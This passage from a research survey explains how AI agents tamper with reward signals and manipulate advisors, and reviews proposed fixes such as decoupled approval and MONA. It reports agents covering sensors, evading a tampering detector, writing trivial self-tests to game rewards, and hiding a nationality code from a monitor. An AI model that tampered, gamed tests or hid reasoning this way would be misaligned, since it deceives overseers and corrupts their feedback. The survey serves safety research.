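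Training must also lead the agent's model to track the real state of the world. In another version of the grid world, the agent can put fake diamonds on its own view and later remove them. It saw the real diamonds beforehand and might see them again, so tracking their real positions helps a model trained to predict its observations. If the robot's cover is permanent, later readings will never depend on the dirt, so a model trained only to predict those readings could stop tracking it. The reward function would then have no accurate estimate of the dirt to score.

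### Giving up value to choose the lesson

A fixed reward function has to be right from the start, so designers often let people correct or train it while the agent works. The agent may then be able to influence the training. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts whatever goal the parent names. Succeeding as a banker is worth 10 points and succeeding as a doctor is worth 1. The child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". The child loses 1 point by asking the mother, whichever goal is right.

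| Parent asked | Value by the banker's goal | Value by the doctor's goal | Goal the child adopts | Value the child counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

Asking the father scores higher under either goal, but the child asks the mother because her answer gives it the goal that is easier to satisfy. The child gives up a point to choose which answer it gets, and it learns nothing from that answer because it already knew what each parent would say.

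Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's policy can change the reward function the agent should expect to end up with. They prove that every riggable process leads to this kind of certain loss under some relabelling of its possible reward functions.

A riggable agent may also avoid learning. In a grid version of the example, each step reduces the reward by 0.1, and an agent that has asked neither parent weights the two goals equally. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoids them and goes straight for the banker's money. It values this at 4.9, but under the doctor's goal it earns −0.1, when it could have earned 0.9.

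### Forbidding evidence that is too good

Four years earlier, *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) had proposed a constraint against this kind of steering. Its agent treats rewards as evidence about an unknown *utility function*, which measures how good each state of the world really is. Everitt and Hutter show that this doesn't help without the constraint, because the agent then ranks its actions exactly as an ordinary reward-maximiser would.

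In one example, a chess agent gives a probability of two-thirds to a utility function under which losing is worth −1, and one-third to another under which losing is worth +1. Playing on is worth 0 under both. If the agent loses on purpose and rigs its sensor to read 1, it will take the reading as proof that losing is good, so it values this plan at 1.

The constraint compares two probabilities for each reading r in a state s. B(r|s) is the agent's prediction of what it will observe. C(r|s) is the probability that s deserves r, given the agent's present beliefs about the utility function. The agent may take an action only if B and C agree in every state the action could lead to. In the chess example, the agent predicts a reading of 1 with certainty, but believes that losing deserves a 1 with a probability of only one-third, so the constraint forbids the plan. With an honest sensor, losing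 is worth

⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × 1 = −⅓,

and the agent plays on.

The proof takes one line. C(u) is the agent's present probability for a utility function u, and C(r|s,u) is 1 if u gives the state s a value of r and 0 otherwise. The probability the agent should expect to give u after seeing the reward is

Σᵣ B(r|s) × C(u) × C(r|s,u) / C(r|s).

If B and C are equal, they cancel, and the sum is C(u). A permitted action therefore can't be expected to move the agent's beliefs towards an easier utility function, and the agent chooses based only on the state of the world.

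A toy test had 20 states, each combining one of five conditions of the world with one of four sensor settings. An ordinary agent always chose a sensor stuck at the highest reading. Under most settings, the constraint limited the other agent to states with an accurate sensor.

The constraint removes the incentive to tamper but doesn't help the agent learn what its actions are worth. Covering the robot's sensor is worth 0 in world A and 1 in world B, but the covered sensor reads 1 in both. A robot that thinks world B is 90 per cent likely is certain that the sensor will read 1, but only 90 per cent confident that the covered state deserves a 1. Because these probabilities differ, the constraint forbids covering the sensor, even though doing so has an expected value of 0.9 and cleaning is worth only 0.6.

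Everitt and Hutter also leave open how to make B and C agree wherever the sensor is accurate, and their proof covers only a single action followed by a single reward. An example from Armstrong and colleagues suggests that a condition on averages may not be enough when there are more rounds. In the example, an agent will play white or black at chess, depending on a coin toss, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two goals, "white wins" and "black wins", without swapping the sides. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the average is unchanged, but the agent can now achieve its goal by losing, which is much easier.

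### Making the goal a fact about the world

Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger property. A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the world determines the right reward function and the agent's observations only reveal it. If the child's parents always agree, asking either of them just shows the child which world it is in. Everitt and colleagues examine two ways of building such a process.

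In *direct learning*, the agent treats what its owner wants as a fixed, unknown fact and her instructions as evidence about it. If her instructions affect the agent's reward only by changing what the agent does next, its only reason to influence them is to make them more informative. This can still cause harm, since the agent could interrogate her to get more information.

In *counterfactual* learning, the agent pursues the goal that people would have given it if it had followed some harmless policy instead. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent told to maximise whatever reward function somebody will write and put in an envelope an hour from now. This agent can write the reward function itself. If it is instead told to maximise what somebody would have written if nobody had switched it on, it gains nothing by forging the note, because the forgery is no evidence of what that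 person would have written.

Both methods need precise definitions in advance. According to Armstrong and colleagues, a process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so designers who want an uninfluenceable process have to decide what counts as asking and who counts as the owner before it starts.

### Ranking the off switch above the task

A different approach is to let the agent keep an imperfect task reward and rank other things above it. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an assistant five objectives, in order of weight:

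1. *Deference*: +1 for proposing an action and waiting for approval, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.
2. *Switch access*: a penalty for changing the probability that the off switch works.
3. *Truthfulness*: +1 if everything it says is true, −1 otherwise.
4. *Caution*: a penalty of up to 1 for changing how well the world could serve a range of other goals.
5. *Task*: a value between −B and B.

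The weights have to be far enough apart that gains on the lower-weighted terms cannot make up for a loss of deference. With B = 1, the weights 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 meet the conditions. An assistant that waits scores 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1 at worst, while one that acts without approval scores −7 + 4 + 1 = −2 at best, so the best policy is always to wait.

Nayebi proves that, in a one-round game, the best policy also leaves the switch alone, tells the truth, has the least possible impact and pursues the task only within those limits. This holds however the person decides whether to approve. But the proof assumes that waiting never disables the switch, so it does not cover an agent that cuts the cable while it waits. The agent can also choose which truths to tell. Among true messages with the least impact, it sends the one whose effect on the person's decision is best for the task. It could therefore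 make the same one-sided argument as Kosoy's diary, unless the caution term happens to penalise it.

Approval protects people only if the person who gives it is paying attention. Nayebi gives an example in which the proposed action is worth −2, switching the assistant off is worth −1, and the person approves everything. The assistant waits for approval, gets it and takes the harmful action, yet it counts as fully corrigible throughout. To show that people don't end up worse off, Nayebi has to assume that the person switches the assistant off whenever that has the higher expected value, and that being switched off is at least neutral on average.

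A further theorem allows for imperfect learning. With the weights above, the probability that the assistant acts without approval, lies or has an avoidable impact is at most about 2.3ε, where ε is the value lost to imperfect planning plus four times the largest error in the learned objective. If planning loses 0.01 and the largest error is 0.005, the bound is 7 per cent. However, the bound holds only if the error is this small in every possible history, including those in which the agent has interfered with whatever measures its deference, so for a robot that can cover its sensor, the theorem assumes that much of the problem is already solved.

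The guarantee weakens further over many rounds, because an agent might give up deference now for something worth more later. For the proof to work, each safety margin has to exceed

2(α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅) × γ/(1 − γ),

where the α's are the five weights. Nayebi states that suitable weights exist if the discount factor γ is below 1/3 when the caution penalty is all or nothing, and below a smaller limit when the penalty can take values in between. The conditions look stricter than that. The margin for caution is at most α₄, while the first four weights add up to more than 4α₄, so γ has to be below 1/9. That is a horizon of little more than one round. Nayebi suggests clipping rewards when γ is larger, but clipping that shrinks everything in proportion would shrink the margins too. An agent that applied the four safety tests separately in each round, without adding up later rounds, would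 avoid the difficulty, but the theorem is about an agent that maximises the discounted sum.

Nayebi calls this the "first implementable framework" for corrigibility. Holtman had already built a safety layer for utility-maximising agents, described in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019). Holtman tested the layer in a simulator and proved that it works in a large class of "non-hostile universes", where nothing is strong enough to break it.

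### When the agent misunderstands its advisor

These designs differ in how much they depend on the agent understanding its supervisor. Direct learning depends on this most. The agent never observes the true reward, so it can't learn from experience how the supervisor's words relate to what she wants, and the designers have to supply that link.

Suppose the robot is 95 per cent sure that its owner wants it to mop at night, and she tells it to stop. If she wanted the mopping, she would say this only 1 per cent of the time, and if she didn't, 80 per cent of the time. A robot that knows this lowers its confidence to about 19 per cent and stops. But if its designers assumed that she often complains, and would say "stop" 40 per cent of the time even when she wants the mopping, its confidence falls only to about 90 per cent, so it treats her protest as noise and keeps mopping.

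A wrong model can also lead an agent to corrupt its advisor without trying to steer the answer. In the grid world of Armstrong and colleagues, one agent expects each parent to be equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other. It asks the father because he is nearer, and expects a value of 5.2. If the mother's answer is the one that counts, asking the father has a true value of 2.45, compared with 5.0 for asking the mother. Similarly, a robot that thinks its owner's answers are as informative when she is tired as when she is rested may tire her out because she then answers faster.

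Everitt and Hutter's consistency constraint fails in another way, when the robot underestimates how often its owner is pleased with a clean floor. Honest praise will then be more frequent than the robot's beliefs about her imply, so the constraint forbids cleaning for the same reason that it forbids covering the sensor. The robot may have no permitted action left.

With counterfactual learning, designers don't need to specify how the owner's words relate to her wishes. The agent can learn this from experience, provided she would give feedback in the same way in the imagined world. But it may ignore a real correction that she would not have made in that world. For example, if the harmless policy is to stand still, she would never need to tell the robot to stop scratching the parquet, so it may ignore her when she does. It would also disregard a change of mind that she considers entirely her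 own if it came from watching the robot work.

An agent that scores plans with today's reward function and ignores future updates needs no model of the owner. It can't misread her correction, because the correction replaces its reward function. For the same reason, it accepts a bad update from a confused owner as readily as a good one, and it can't prepare for corrections it could have foreseen.

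Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. The robot would infer what its owner wants, but plan as if its method of inference will never change, so it has no reason to stop her from replacing that method. If it starts to dismiss her protests as grumbling, she can switch the inference off and give it a fixed scoring program. But she has to notice the mistake first, and she may not if the robot has accidentally worn her down.

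## Can training feedback be collected so that tampering is not rewarded?

An objective that makes tampering worthless helps only if the agent maximises it, and developers can't simply install an objective in a neural network. But they choose how to collect the feedback the network learns from, and they can try to collect it so that an action gets no credit for the corruption it causes.

### Rating an action the agent didn't take

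Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, propose a method with four steps in each round:

1. The agent draws an action from its policy and carries it out.
2. It draws another action, the *query*, independently from the same policy.
3. The advisor rates how good the query would be in the current state, taking its long-term consequences into account.
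4. The training algorithm makes the query more or less likely, depending on the rating that arrives.

The action from step 1 may have corrupted the channel that carries the rating, but the rating is about the query, so the corrupting action gets no special benefit from it. Since each rating already covers the long term, the algorithm doesn't add up later ratings, which amounts to a discount factor of 0.

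Suppose the robot's owner sends her ratings through a keypad. The robot can clean, which she rates 1, or jam the keypad, which she rates 0. Jamming makes that round's rating arrive 10 points too high. Uesato and colleagues use the same numbers in a small test case.

The robot learns by *policy gradient*, a standard method that adjusts the policy directly. Here the policy has one adjustable number, θ, and the robot jams the keypad with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). After each round, the algorithm changes θ in proportion to

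rating × push,

where the push is the derivative of the logarithm of the rated action's probability. It equals 1 − p if the rating is about jamming and −p if it is about cleaning. A positive update makes jamming more likely.

Suppose p is currently 0.1. In ordinary, coupled training, the rating is about the action the robot took.

| Action taken and rated | Probability | Rating received | Push | Contribution to average update |
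|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.9 | 1 | −0.1 | −0.09 |
| Jam | 0.1 | 10 | +0.9 | +0.90 |

The average update is +0.81, so the robot learns to jam the keypad. With decoupled approval, there are four cases.

| Action taken | Query | Probability | Rating received | Push | Contribution to average update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 0.81 | 1 | −0.1 | −0.081 |
| Clean | Jam | 0.09 | 0 | +0.9 | 0 |
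| Jam | Clean | 0.09 | 11 | −0.1 | −0.099 |
| Jam | Jam | 0.01 | 10 | +0.9 | +0.090 |

The average update is now −0.09, so the robot learns to clean. A robot with a keypad that can't jam would have exactly the same average update.

The rating received is the true rating plus the corruption. Because the robot draws the query independently of its action, the average of corruption × push equals the average corruption times the average push. The average push is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × (−0.1) = 0, so the corruption contributes nothing on average, however large it is.

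It does add noise. A single update typically differs from the average by about 0.96, compared with 0.03 if the keypad can't jam. The drift towards cleaning outweighs this noise only after more than 100 rounds.

### When the error doesn't cancel

The proof assumes that, in any given state, corruption adds the same amount to the advisor's rating of every action. The amount can vary between states, so it can depend on what the agent has just done. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings.

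Decoupled approval collects every rating in the agent's current state, so it can't correct a false rating by majority vote, as a method with independent observers could. It works only because the error is the same for every query.

A covered sensor breaks the assumption because it replaces every reading with 1 instead of adding to it. A cover that lasts only one round does little harm, because the ratings from covered rounds carry no information and the others still favour cleaning. If the sensor is covered in one round out of ten, the average update changes from −0.09 to −0.081. But if the cover is permanent, every later rating is 1 and the robot stops learning. Decoupling removes the reward for tampering, but the robot can still tamper by chance while learning. Decoupling also doesn't protect against traps, which was the purpose of delegation.

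A worse case is an action that raises only its own rating, which Uesato and colleagues call *self-aggrandizing*. Suppose the robot gives a speech in favour of speeches instead of jamming the keypad. For that round, the owner rates speeches 10 points higher and everything else as before. A query about speeches gets an average rating of 10p, while cleaning still gets 1, so the updates favour cleaning only if p is below 0.1. Uesato and colleagues similarly suggest that the guarantee might survive if such actions are rare enough. But if the speech changes the owner's mind for good, she rates speeches highly whatever the robot does next, and decoupling no longer helps.

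Even when the assumption holds, the choice of learning algorithm matters. While a robot trained by Q-learning happens to prefer jamming, it jams and asks about jamming more often, so most of its ratings for jamming come from periods when the keypad is jammed. Although the query and the action are independent within each round, they are correlated over the whole of training. Uesato and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to ratings of actions that the agent rarely asks about. In the two-action test, the corrected agent preferred the desired action more than 80 per cent of the time in 98 of 100 runs. The agent did so in 15 per cent of runs without the correction, and in no runs with coupled ratings.

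### Storing the reward in movable blocks

To test decoupled approval on a neural network, the researchers, all at DeepMind, needed an environment in which an agent could tamper. Most simulators send the reward to the agent through a channel that nothing in the simulated world can alter. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a three-dimensional world without such a channel. It stores each number as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push. Pushing one block corrupts the next reading, and pushing the other corrupts every later reading as well.

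In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each, and a large apple worth 10 lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the reading was ever wrong by more than 10. The table gives the average true reward per episode.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | True reward |
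|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Coupled approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Coupled approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary training with a secure reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with a secure channel had no reason to touch the blocks, so its 6 per cent tampering rate probably reflects accidental collisions. Decoupled policy gradient had the same rate. Each figure averages two training runs. For the approval agents, the tampering rates of separate runs differed by less than 3 percentage points, so the gap between coupled and decoupled approval is unlikely to be due to chance.

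Maximising immediate approval, without decoupling, produced most of the improvement over ordinary training. The agent would still pick up and throw a block if it met one on the way to an apple, but it didn't go looking for blocks. The comparison favours approval, though, because a network that had already learned the task from true rewards supplied the ratings in place of a human advisor.

The tampering detector caught every episode with tampering when the agent had not trained against it. An agent that had trained against it learned to turn back and forth between the blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes.

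In another task, Uesato and colleagues used an approval network that had learned to avoid tampering, and both coupled and decoupled agents tampered in only 1 to 3 per cent of episodes. Decoupling therefore seems to matter most when the advisor can't recognise tampering.

### Giving no credit for preparation

The agents that threw blocks only when they came across them suggest a method that relies on short-sightedness alone. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train an agent to maximise

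immediate reward + approval,

where approval is the advisor's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The name stands for *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*. The agent may still carry out long plans, but the foresight in them has to come from the advisor.

Suppose the sensor is on the ceiling, so the robot must fetch a ladder before it can cover the sensor. Fetching the ladder takes one round and earns nothing. With a horizon of 100 rounds, ordinary training values fetching the ladder at 0.99 and cleaning at 0.6, because it counts the later readings of 1 toward the value of fetching the ladder. Under MONA, fetching the ladder earns 0 plus the value the owner places on having a ladder. If she sees no use for one, the robot keeps cleaning, even though no one has thought of the danger to the sensor.

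The owner might approve of fetching the ladder for another reason, such as dusting the lamp. The robot would then fetch it and be one step away from covering the sensor. That step earns 1 immediately, compared with 0.6 for cleaning, so the robot takes it unless the owner rates it at least 0.4 below cleaning. MONA stops an agent from learning to create such opportunities, but the agent can still use one that arises for another reason.

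Farquhar and colleagues use an incentive diagram to prove the corresponding result. When the agent chooses an action, it has an incentive to control the state, reward and approval at that step, but not at later steps.

MONA helps against schemes that take several steps and produce reward before the training episode ends. Ordinary training doesn't reinforce a scheme whose reward comes only after the episode ends, so MONA has no advantage there.

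### Ten identical tests and a coded loan summary

Two experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024. In both, the agent acts twice, and the ordinary and MONA versions get the same rewards. The only difference is that ordinary training also credits the first action with the reward for the second.

In the programming task, the model writes ten tests for a problem and then a program to pass them. Another copy of the model checks whether each test is correct, but not whether the tests cover the problem well. The program's reward depends on the share of the model's own tests it passes, with a small penalty for length.

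After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to cheat. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, each on an already sorted list, and a program that returned its input unchanged. Later it wrote programs that always returned the same constant. The MONA agent wrote more varied tests and a program that sorted the list. It earned less training reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. This pattern appeared across ten runs of each method.

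The set-up was somewhat artificial. Gemini could already solve such problems, so the researchers instructed it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They think the instruction subtly affected what Gemini learned.

In the other task, the model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the loan using only the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the decision scored as correct, while comparing income with expenses predicted it 70 per cent of the time. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

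The MONA agent scored close to that limit. The ordinary agent scored above it, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality in its summaries. It had learned to describe the same finances more gloomily when the applicant was English. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's hardly changed.

The experiment shows that rewarding the final decision can produce hidden codes, but it is weaker evidence that the monitor caused the model to hide its reasoning. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward so that it rewarded mentioning nationality, and the ordinary agent still put nationality into code. They suspect that Gemini was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

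Ordinary training doesn't always find a way to cheat. In an auction task that Farquhar and colleagues describe in an appendix, two bidding agents could have earned more by agreeing on who would win each round at a low price. The agents tried several ways of coordinating, including signals hidden in their bids, but never settled on one, so the task couldn't show whether MONA would have prevented collusion.

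### The camera that a box can block

The third experiment most closely resembles the case of the robot and its sensor. In Camera Dropbox, an agent on a four-by-four grid is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. It earns 1 for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first pushes a box in front of the camera, blocking its view, it can earn the reward for both boxes.

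Suppose the honest route takes 10 steps and the dishonest one 20. The designers' intended reward counts the second box as −1.

| Route | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| Push one box in | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Block the camera, then push both in | 1.8 | −0.2 |

Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the training algorithm optimized. With accurate approval and a one-step horizon, which is MONA, the agent learned to push in a single box. As the horizon grew, the agent blocked the camera from more starting positions. With noisier approval, it needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even when approval was very noisy, at least one horizon length gave good results without any blocking.

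MONA also worked on an agent that always blocked the camera at the start of training. The agent learned to push in one box instead, in about as many steps as an agent learning from scratch. This suggests that MONA changes which behaviour is rewarded, and doesn't merely keep the agent from discovering that it can block the camera.

Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval in these tests from a policy that already solved the task perfectly and honestly, then added noise. This approval was better than designers can usually expect, because they would have little need to train an agent if they already had such a policy.

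*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) confirms the main result using the reference data that Farquhar and colleagues released, and also tests less ideal sources of approval, including learned classifiers. In pilot runs, the agents with learned approval never cheated, but they lost much of their ability to do the task. The runs lasted only 768 to 3,072 training steps. An agent that has barely learned to push a box into a hole may also be unable to block a camera, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval prevents it until someone trains a capable agent in the same way.

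### Where the advisor's foresight comes from

MONA requires the advisor to judge an action before seeing its effects, because approval that depends on results rewards the agent for corrupting those results. The advisor therefore has to predict the effects, which is less accurate than observing them.

Farquhar and colleagues show the danger with the loan task. They had a frozen copy of the model decide from each summary, and based the approval on how that decision turned out. The agent never got credit for its own later decisions, so it had nothing to gain by coordinating with itself. Instead, it learned to coordinate with the frozen copy, using the summary's tone to sway it, and nationality again affected the decisions.

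There are several options between pure prediction and waiting for results:

- The advisor approves only steps that would help her finish the task herself. This is among the safest options, but it limits the agent to plans she could carry out.
- She rates how useful a step looks, assuming the agent will carry on from there. This allows plans that she can follow but couldn't have made.
- She asks better forecasters, such as a prediction market. In the loan task, traders might notice the hidden code, predict a high reward and so push up the approval for cheating without telling her why.
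- She completes the task from that point, in a simulator or in reality, and rates the step by the result. The agent then gains by nudging her towards finishing a cheat that she doesn't recognise.

Feedback given after the outcome is known could help against answers that sound good but turn out badly. Farquhar and colleagues discuss 2025 work by Liang and others that tries to reduce flattery by showing raters an answer's simulated outcome before they rate it. But this ties approval to outcomes again, which is how the multi-step cheating came back in the loan task. Farquhar and colleagues would rather keep ratings based on raters' predictions and reduce flattery by other means, such as giving raters better tools.

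### What the methods cost

MONA gives up plans that work for reasons the advisor can't see. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be very unlikely to produce such a move, because no human advisor would have approved it beforehand. This would be a pure loss in Go, where the rules define winning exactly. When the reward might be wrong, a move that nobody understands could be brilliant or a way of cheating, and MONA avoids both.

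The agent can still outperform its advisor. Suppose approval for each action equals the value an expert would get by taking over after that action. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the trained agent then does at least as well as the expert from every state, measured by observed reward, because it picks the best next step according to the expert's forecasts. If those forecasts assume optimal behavior after each action, the agent acts optimally. These results also assume perfect training.

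People have to supply the ratings, which takes a lot of time. The REALab agents trained for about 100 million steps, and an advisor who rated one step a second would need more than three years without a break. Uesato and colleagues point to earlier approval-based systems that learned simple video games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback, so the number of ratings could be much smaller. But decoupling makes each rating harder to give. While watching the robot vacuum the kitchen, the owner has to judge what would happen if it mopped the hall instead.

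MONA's protection also depends on the size of each step. If "tidy the house" is one step, the agent can fit a whole scheme for covering the sensor inside it, and MONA offers no protection. Smaller steps are easier to check, but there are more of them, and the agent finds fewer good plans by itself. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step as large as the advisor can still judge accurately. They admit that this may severely limit a very capable agent, and that the size of the limit is unknown.

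Because of these costs, they advised developers in January 2025 to improve monitoring first and not to use MONA on the systems of the time. They also warned against ordinary long-horizon training with a monitor's verdict in the reward, unless the developer can tolerate hidden reasoning. OpenAI guards against a similar problem by hiding the model's reasoning from its automated graders during training ("Towards safety cases for frontier AI training", September 2026). However, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, graders did see the reasoning in some runs for recent models.

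### Cheating in a single step

In the programming task, a MONA agent could still cheat in its second action by writing a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers. Flattery in a chat also takes only one step, since the user rates the flattering reply itself. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step cheating is usually easier to detect than a scheme spread over many steps. They call this a pragmatic argument, and it is less convincing when the single step is a persuasive message to the rater. Letting the agent explain its action before the advisor rates it can improve her judgement, but it also gives the agent a chance to mislead her.

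Removing a reward for scheming also doesn't guarantee that the agent won't scheme. It may take the first step of a cheat by accident, because that step looks good for other reasons. A language model may also bring habits or aims from earlier training that these rewards don't affect. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in 2020 that an agent can learn to plan for later rewards even if its training is short-sighted, and Farquhar and colleagues cite this as a reason for doubt.

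When an advisor's judgement can wear down, neither MONA nor decoupled approval gives a robot a reason to flatter its owner today so that she will be easier to please next month. But MONA still rewards flattery that raises today's rating, and a robot that flatters her every day for that small gain may wear down her judgement without planning to. Decoupled approval also removes the daily gain if flattery improves her mood and she rates everything a little higher, but it fails if she comes to like the flattery itself.

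## When does influencing an advisor count as manipulation?

In the delegation theorems, each hypothesis already specifies which states are corrupt. It is easy to classify a state as corrupt when someone has cut a cable, but much harder when the robot has changed its owner's mind, because teaching and honest argument also change what people approve of.

Suppose the owner rates daytime mopping 0.5 and night mopping only 0.4, because of the noise. The robot has three ways to raise her rating of night mopping to 0.8:

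- It informs her that the floor has hours to dry overnight, so nobody will slip on it.
- It flatters her by remarking that clever people run their robots at night.
- It habituates her by mopping for one minute the first night and a minute longer each night after that, until she stops noticing the noise.

Her later ratings are the same in each case, so nobody can tell from them what the robot did. Most people would accept the explanation and object to the flattery. Habituation is harder to judge because people get used to living beside a railway in much the same way, but a robot could use habituation to get her used to dirty floors.

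The guarantees depend on which changes of mind count as corruption. Counting all of them would require a sane advisor to avoid any conversation that might teach her something, while counting none would allow the robot to pressure her until she gives in.

### A reward function for each state of mind

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, which adds a person's *cognitive state*, θ, to the state of the world. θ includes anything that affects how she evaluates things, such as her preferences, beliefs and mood. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and the agent's actions can change both θ and the world.

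Each reward function can score any round, including rounds in which the person is in a different cognitive state. So the owner can object today to a future in which she happily lives with dirty floors.

If one policy is best according to every reward function she could come to have, the agent can follow it. Otherwise the process is *normatively ambiguous*, and somebody has to choose whose standards count.

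In the main example, a recommender system decides each round whether to show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he reverts to his natural self when the system stops showing them.

| Who judges the round | Without the theories | With the theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Bob the conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The next table applies four of them to ten rounds that begin with natural Bob.

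| Objective | Whose standards count | Never show | Always show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's in each round | 100 | 800 |
| Final reward | Bob's at the end | 100 | 1,000 |
| Initial reward | Bob's at the start | 100 | −1,000 |
| ParetoUD | Those of every Bob, each with a veto | Allowed | Forbidden |

Under real-time reward, converting Bob earns 110 less than leaving him alone in the first round and 90 more in every later round, so it yields more total reward whenever there are at least three rounds. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two reward functions and a one-way change between them. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, an agent that optimizes real-time reward over a long enough horizon will bring the change about. They compare this objective to that of recommender systems trained on clicks.

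Under final reward, converting Bob is worthwhile even in a single round, because he ends the round as a conspiracy theorist and values the round at 100. Carroll and colleagues think this resembles the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate a response only after it has influenced them.

An agent that serves Bob's initial reward function protects natural Bob. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the agent learns his reward function, the agent will keep him one, and will convert him again if he recovers. Such an agent can also lead a person to reject the standards it serves. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but never starts. An agent that serves this ambition will push him to become one, even though he will hate the life once he has it.

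ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, allows only policies that every reachable self rates at least as highly as inaction. Among these, it picks one where switching to another allowed policy can't raise one self's rating without lowering another's. Natural Bob rates being shown a single conspiracy theory as a loss of 110, so the agent may never show him one.

The same rule would stop the robot from introducing night mopping through honest explanation. By the owner's present standards, night mopping scores 0.4 and the usual daytime mopping scores 0.5, so the plan would be rejected. The designers could instead have the robot judge the plan by what she would want if her beliefs were correct. Night mopping would then score 0.8 from the start, and the explanation would be harmless. But the designers would have to separate her beliefs from her tastes and decide which beliefs are correct.

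A shorter horizon, as in MONA, prevents some kinds of influence but encourages others. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a system that looks one round ahead shows clickbait, while one that looks further ahead avoids it because the user would lose trust in its recommendations. They say this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

### The same numbers with a different story

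Suppose an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch, to exercise. While tired, she values being left alone at 10 and being nudged at −100. A nudge makes her energetic, and she then values being left alone at −100 and being nudged at 100.

These numbers are the same as Bob's. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and the trainer to nudge Diana, but an objective that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases alike. More information could distinguish them, such as the fact that the theories are false and the exercise is healthy. Carroll and colleagues accept this, but doubt that designers could collect everything relevant for a system that talks to people about politics, hobbies and travel.

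Defenders of real-time reward might reply that −100 must be too mild if natural Bob really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist. Over ten rounds, he could protect himself by rating the first exposure below −800. But the conspiracy theorist could then raise his rating of each exposure from 100 to 1,000, natural Bob would have to lower his again, and this would continue indefinitely.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers have two options, each with a risk. They can allow only influence that is good by everyone's standards, including those of the person's other selves, but the agent may then do almost nothing. Or they can decide which influence is acceptable, and may get it wrong. All eight objectives err in one direction or the other. The small examples show only that each objective can fail, so they don't rule out a better one. The comparison of Bob and Diana is stronger evidence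 because it applies to any objective that uses only the numbers in the model.

### A game between successive selves

Kosoy once thought that the standards that count are those in the person's present reward function. Commenting on Armstrong's *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model* (2017), she wrote that freezing this function seemed correct by definition, because someone who designs an agent today would rationally give it their own current goals. This is the initial-reward objective, so it causes the same problems for Bob and Derek.

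In August 2019, she suggested treating the person at different times as different players in a game. In each state s, the person has a separate reward function, which assigns a value r(s, t) to every state t. The player for state s controls what happens in that state and judges the future by that state's reward function.

As the agent learns, its behavior should approach a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. The agent's regret is the most that any one player could still gain by such a change. In the simplest version, whenever the agent reaches a state, it learns how the person there values all the states it has visited before.

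For Bob, let the two states be "natural" and "conspiracy theorist", with the values given earlier. The natural player gets 10 a round if he stays and −100 if he moves, so he stays. The conspiracy theorist also stays, because he gets 100 rather than −100. Unlike a real-time agent, an agent in this equilibrium never converts natural Bob, but it also never helps a conspiracy theorist recover. It leaves Diana on the couch too, so the game doesn't solve the problem of identical numbers.

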